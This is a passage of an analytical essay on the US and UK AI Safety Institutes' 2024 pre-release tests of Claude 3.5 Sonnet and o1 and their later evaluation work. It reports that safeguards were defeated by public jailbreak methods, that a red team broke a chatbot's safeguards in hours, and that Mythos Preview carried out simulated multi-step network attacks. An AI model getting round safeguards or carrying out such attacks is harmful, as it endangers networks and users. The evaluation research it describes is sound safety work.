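o1's most surprising result came from a test called Bugged Tools. The agent has to complete tasks with software tools that may contain bugs, and must respond correctly when it meets one. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview, 72% for Sonnet 3.5 (new) and 60% for Sonnet 3.5 (old). The test had 1,000 variants and UK AISI ran each ten times, so chance cannot explain the gap.

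The Bugged Tools test also affected a headline score. US AISI and UK AISI list it under general reasoning, but their published averages can be reproduced only if it is counted under software engineering. On that basis, o1 scored 50% in software engineering and Sonnet 3.5 (new) scored 67%. Without Bugged Tools, the scores would be 54% and 66%, and the gap would be about a third smaller.

o1 may have been bad at noticing bugs, or the version that the institutes received may have been bad at using the tools. They had already had to work around its trouble with tools, and they warned that a version better optimised for tool use might score higher. o1 also solved 64% of the variants at least once in ten attempts, so many of its failures were on problems it could sometimes solve.

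METR had similar trouble with an earlier version of o1. According to OpenAI, METR judged that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. UK AISI hoped to get this kind of information from technical discussions with companies. With a simple scaffold, o1 did worse than a public model on METR's tasks. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having the agent choose among six options at each step, o1 did better than the best public model had done with the simple scaffold.

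However, the fault did not hold o1 back on every task that required tools. With the institutes' repairs in place, o1 beat all the reference models at answering questions by browsing the web. The weakness may also have persisted in later versions. In OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tests, a nearly final o1 solved 13% of the university-level tasks, compared with 25% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better ability to follow instructions.

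The low score on Bugged Tools therefore probably reflects difficulty with tools and instructions more than an inability to reason about bugs, and some of that difficulty may have remained in the released model. The institutes could have found out by running the same 1,000 variants on the public version after 5 December. The answer mattered at the time because o1 was the strongest of the 86 models Epoch AI then tracked, according to its *o1* entry. It has since fallen to 124th of 248.

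The institutes' repairs to the agent seem to have worked in some areas. US AISI found that o1 led o1-preview by ten points on Cybench, even though it was testing an early and faulty version of o1. OpenAI's own tests had not shown this advantage. On its professional-level cyber tasks, o1 scored 13% and o1-preview 16%. The tasks and settings differed, so the percentages are not comparable between the two sets of tests.

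## How outsiders judged the exercises, and what later testing adds

Few outsiders commented on the two exercises. Most published judgments concern the institutes in general or the policy of voluntary testing, and the most detailed one predates both tests. The institutes' later work is a second kind of evidence, although their staff, their budgets and the models have changed since 2024.

### Comments on the exercises

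The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, gave the most direct verdict in its response to the Sonnet report. It noted that the model, when given software tools, had matched or beaten human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, which the group thought could help someone engineer a harmful organism. It also noted that publicly available methods had defeated the model's safeguards in most cases. The group argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall, and its successor would face a long delay. At a minimum, it wanted Congress to authorise US AISI by law.

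The results support the point about safeguards better than the point about biology, which relies on the model's best category out of five. In three of the others, the model did worse than the experts. The comparison with a recall depends on the model having failed a test, but the institutes had set no pass mark, and other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Recalling Sonnet 3.5 (new) alone would have left those models on sale. The group could reply that this is an argument for stricter rules across the industry. But the group's minimum demand was modest, since authorisation alone would have made US AISI harder to abolish without giving it any power over releases.

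Press coverage was mostly descriptive. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and noted that the institutes had run separate tests and, for biology, published only the American results. TIME reported that the institutes had found the new Claude model better than any other they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. That ranking was firmer than the data supported, since the model led by only two points in UK AISI's software tests and US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the June version.

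The short access period seems to have attracted little discussion. The nearest example is *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the earlier model of June 2024, which UK AISI tested without US AISI. The post inferred that UK AISI had only "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better, and pointed out that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Testers with shallow access might miss a dangerous ability that users, with much more time, would eventually find. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the worry was reasonable. The helpful-only version of the new model that US AISI received in the autumn only partly answers the objection, because its use was narrow.

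Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have replied publicly to these comments, though both have supported government testing in general. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, quotes Anthropic co-founder Clark calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American institute more money and support, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

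### Competence, power and effect

In January 2025 TIME judged that UK AISI had won the AI industry's respect "in a remarkably short time" by doing world-class safety testing inside a government. The institute had tested 16 models, including at least three before launch (Sonnet, o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra). Two people with knowledge of the Gemini Ultra test told TIME that it had found no significant new risks.

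The tested companies' respect for the British institute is ambiguous evidence of skill, because a lenient tester might have earned it too. TIME reports that British officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them. The popularity of the institute's Inspect framework among businesses and other governments is better evidence, since they could have chosen something else. TIME praised only the British institute and did not expect the American one to rein in the technology companies.

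The fullest argument against voluntary testing came in May 2024, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). After interviewing dozens of specialists, this British research body gave three reasons why tests of a model cannot establish that it is safe:

- A developer can train a model on the test questions or choose tests that suit it.
- A company can let a government test one version and then sell another, and even small changes may alter a model's behaviour.
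- Safety depends on the product built around the model and on the people who use it.

The article also cited reports that three of the four main developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it requested. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

The autumn exercises allow a partial check of these claims. A developer could not easily have trained on UK AISI's cyber tasks, which were mostly private. On the second point, OpenAI supplied a version of o1 without some of the planned safety measures, but missing protections would make a model look more dangerous, not less. The institutes also retested Sonnet 3.5 (new) after its release, and its cyber scores barely changed, so there is no sign that the model had been switched. Neither exercise addressed the third point, because the institutes tested models and not the products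 that other companies built on them.

The conclusion about statutory power seems too strong. A regulator with the power to block a model would still need people who could test it, and a government can build that skill before it legislates. Ilott and Leung similarly argued that UK AISI's tests gave governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when, and how to intervene". The Ada Lovelace Institute itself now treats technical skill and legal power as separate questions. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it credits UK AISI with world-class technical capacity but still wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release.

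TIME's main reservation was that UK AISI had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. Later evidence partly answers this. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attacks on safeguards, said of the companies that "they actually strengthen their system with us". But his team had recently broken through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, so the repairs had not made the systems secure. None of these examples shows a company delaying or cancelling a release because of the tests, and none concerns Sonnet 3.5 (new) or o1.

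### The two institutes since 2024

The institutes were unequal in 2024 and remain so.

| Late 2026 | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Yearly funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a two-year loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Under a third of the UK total in mid-2026 |
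| Head | Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister | No permanent head; NIST's director is acting |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute, which reported in May 2024 that its technical team had just over 30 researchers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from mid-2026, puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American institute's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The estimates probably differ because only Transformer counts the loan.

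UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, but its current research is broader than the new name suggests. It covers cyberattacks, safeguards, whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether people can keep control of them, and how they influence people's opinions. Pay is still a difficulty. The New York Times reports that most staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The Times also reports that the institute does not learn how the leading models are trained. The institute itself now claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but does not specify what it sees.

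The American institute's mission changed more. NIST now describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, assesses foreign models, and opposes foreign rules it considers burdensome to American companies. It had three heads in four months of 2026. The White House removed the first, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director took over temporarily, as the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) recounted in a letter to the commerce secretary. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics told the Associated Press that political control might lead to altered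 or muted findings, while others thought the move could bring the institute more influence and money.

CAISI's access to models has nevertheless widened. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with which it has testing agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the agreements allow developers to supply models with reduced or no safeguards. That could remove one obstacle in the 2024 tests, where a model's refusal to do a task might have hidden its ability to do it.

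The public now sees less of the results. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the institute to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected, including the Republican senator Ted Budd, whose office described his letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The institute still issues draft guidance on testing methods, and in July it published a report with UK AISI on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

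That report is the closest successor to the two joint reports of 2024, but it came after release. Moonshot had put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They do not seem to have published a joint report on pre-release tests of an American model since December 2024. Some findings now appear in the companies' own documents instead. Transformer notes that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

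The executive order created a separate, classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The government then asks developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before a first release to selected partners. Thirty days would allow the several weeks that UK AISI associated with its most intensive tests. But companies take part voluntarily, and the federation objects that nobody outside the responsible agencies can check the standard or catch errors in applying it.

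### When a government did stop a model

The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued that testers need the power to block a release. In June 2026 the US government used such a power, but its testers had little to do with the decision. According to the University of Surrey, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 1 July.

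The American institute belongs to the same department and seems to have tested one of the models days earlier. Transformer reports that the institute's results apparently had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. A government with the power to block a model may therefore still decide without using test results.

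The episode also showed that British access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. In July a House of Commons committee warned that the UK might not be able to count even on its allies, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that by August the British government was considering making testing before release a legal requirement. Such a law could bind companies that want to sell in Britain, but it could not override an American export ban.

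### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best comparison with the 2024 exercises. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. According to The New York Times, UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive it for safety testing. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, whereas the 2024 findings appeared 28 days after release for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after release for o1. The 2026 evaluation does not give the date access began, so the six days show how quickly UK AISI published but not how long it tested.

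The larger change was in what UK AISI could measure. Its 2024 cyber suite contained only separate puzzles. In 2026 it also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

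UK AISI concluded from these results that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. This conclusion is far more useful to a government than a percentage of puzzles solved, and neither 2024 report contained a test that could have supported it. But three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

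UK AISI was also careful in interpreting Mythos Preview's failure to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. It added that scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Later results justified this caution. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, a month later, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

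Forecasting the pace of progress was harder. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, UK AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded that trend too.

Outsiders made more use of this evaluation than they had of the 2024 reports. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, treated it as independent support for Anthropic's claims about the model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its product as exceptionally powerful, so confirmation from a public body was valuable. Willison also passed on Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding weaknesses as long as someone pays for more tokens, defenders must spend more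 on finding them than attackers spend on exploiting them.

The institute's skill in 2026 is only indirect evidence about its work in 2024. By the time of the Mythos test, it had a much larger technical staff and had spent another 16 months building tests. Its progress shows that it could overcome some early weaknesses, such as the shortage of difficult tasks, and makes it more likely that the 2024 team was competent. But it cannot show whether that team missed something in Sonnet 3.5 (new) or o1. Only new tests of those two models, with better agents and larger budgets, could show that.

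### Outside assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave some private evaluators closer access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, which want to see and assess a model before anyone else, from access for independent evaluators, who test whether it is safe and secure. In 2024 the two institutes were trying to serve both purposes.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

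Irving thought some experiments were possible only at the companies. Assessors embedded in a company are better placed to run them than a government team that receives a nearly finished model for a limited period. METR also has a firmer right to publish than the American institute, whose reports the White House could halt.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. But bank examiners act for a public authority with legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. The two institutes' access in 2024 also depended on the companies' agreement. Governments also have the advantage of classified knowledge, which an assessor without security clearance lacks, however much of the company it can see.
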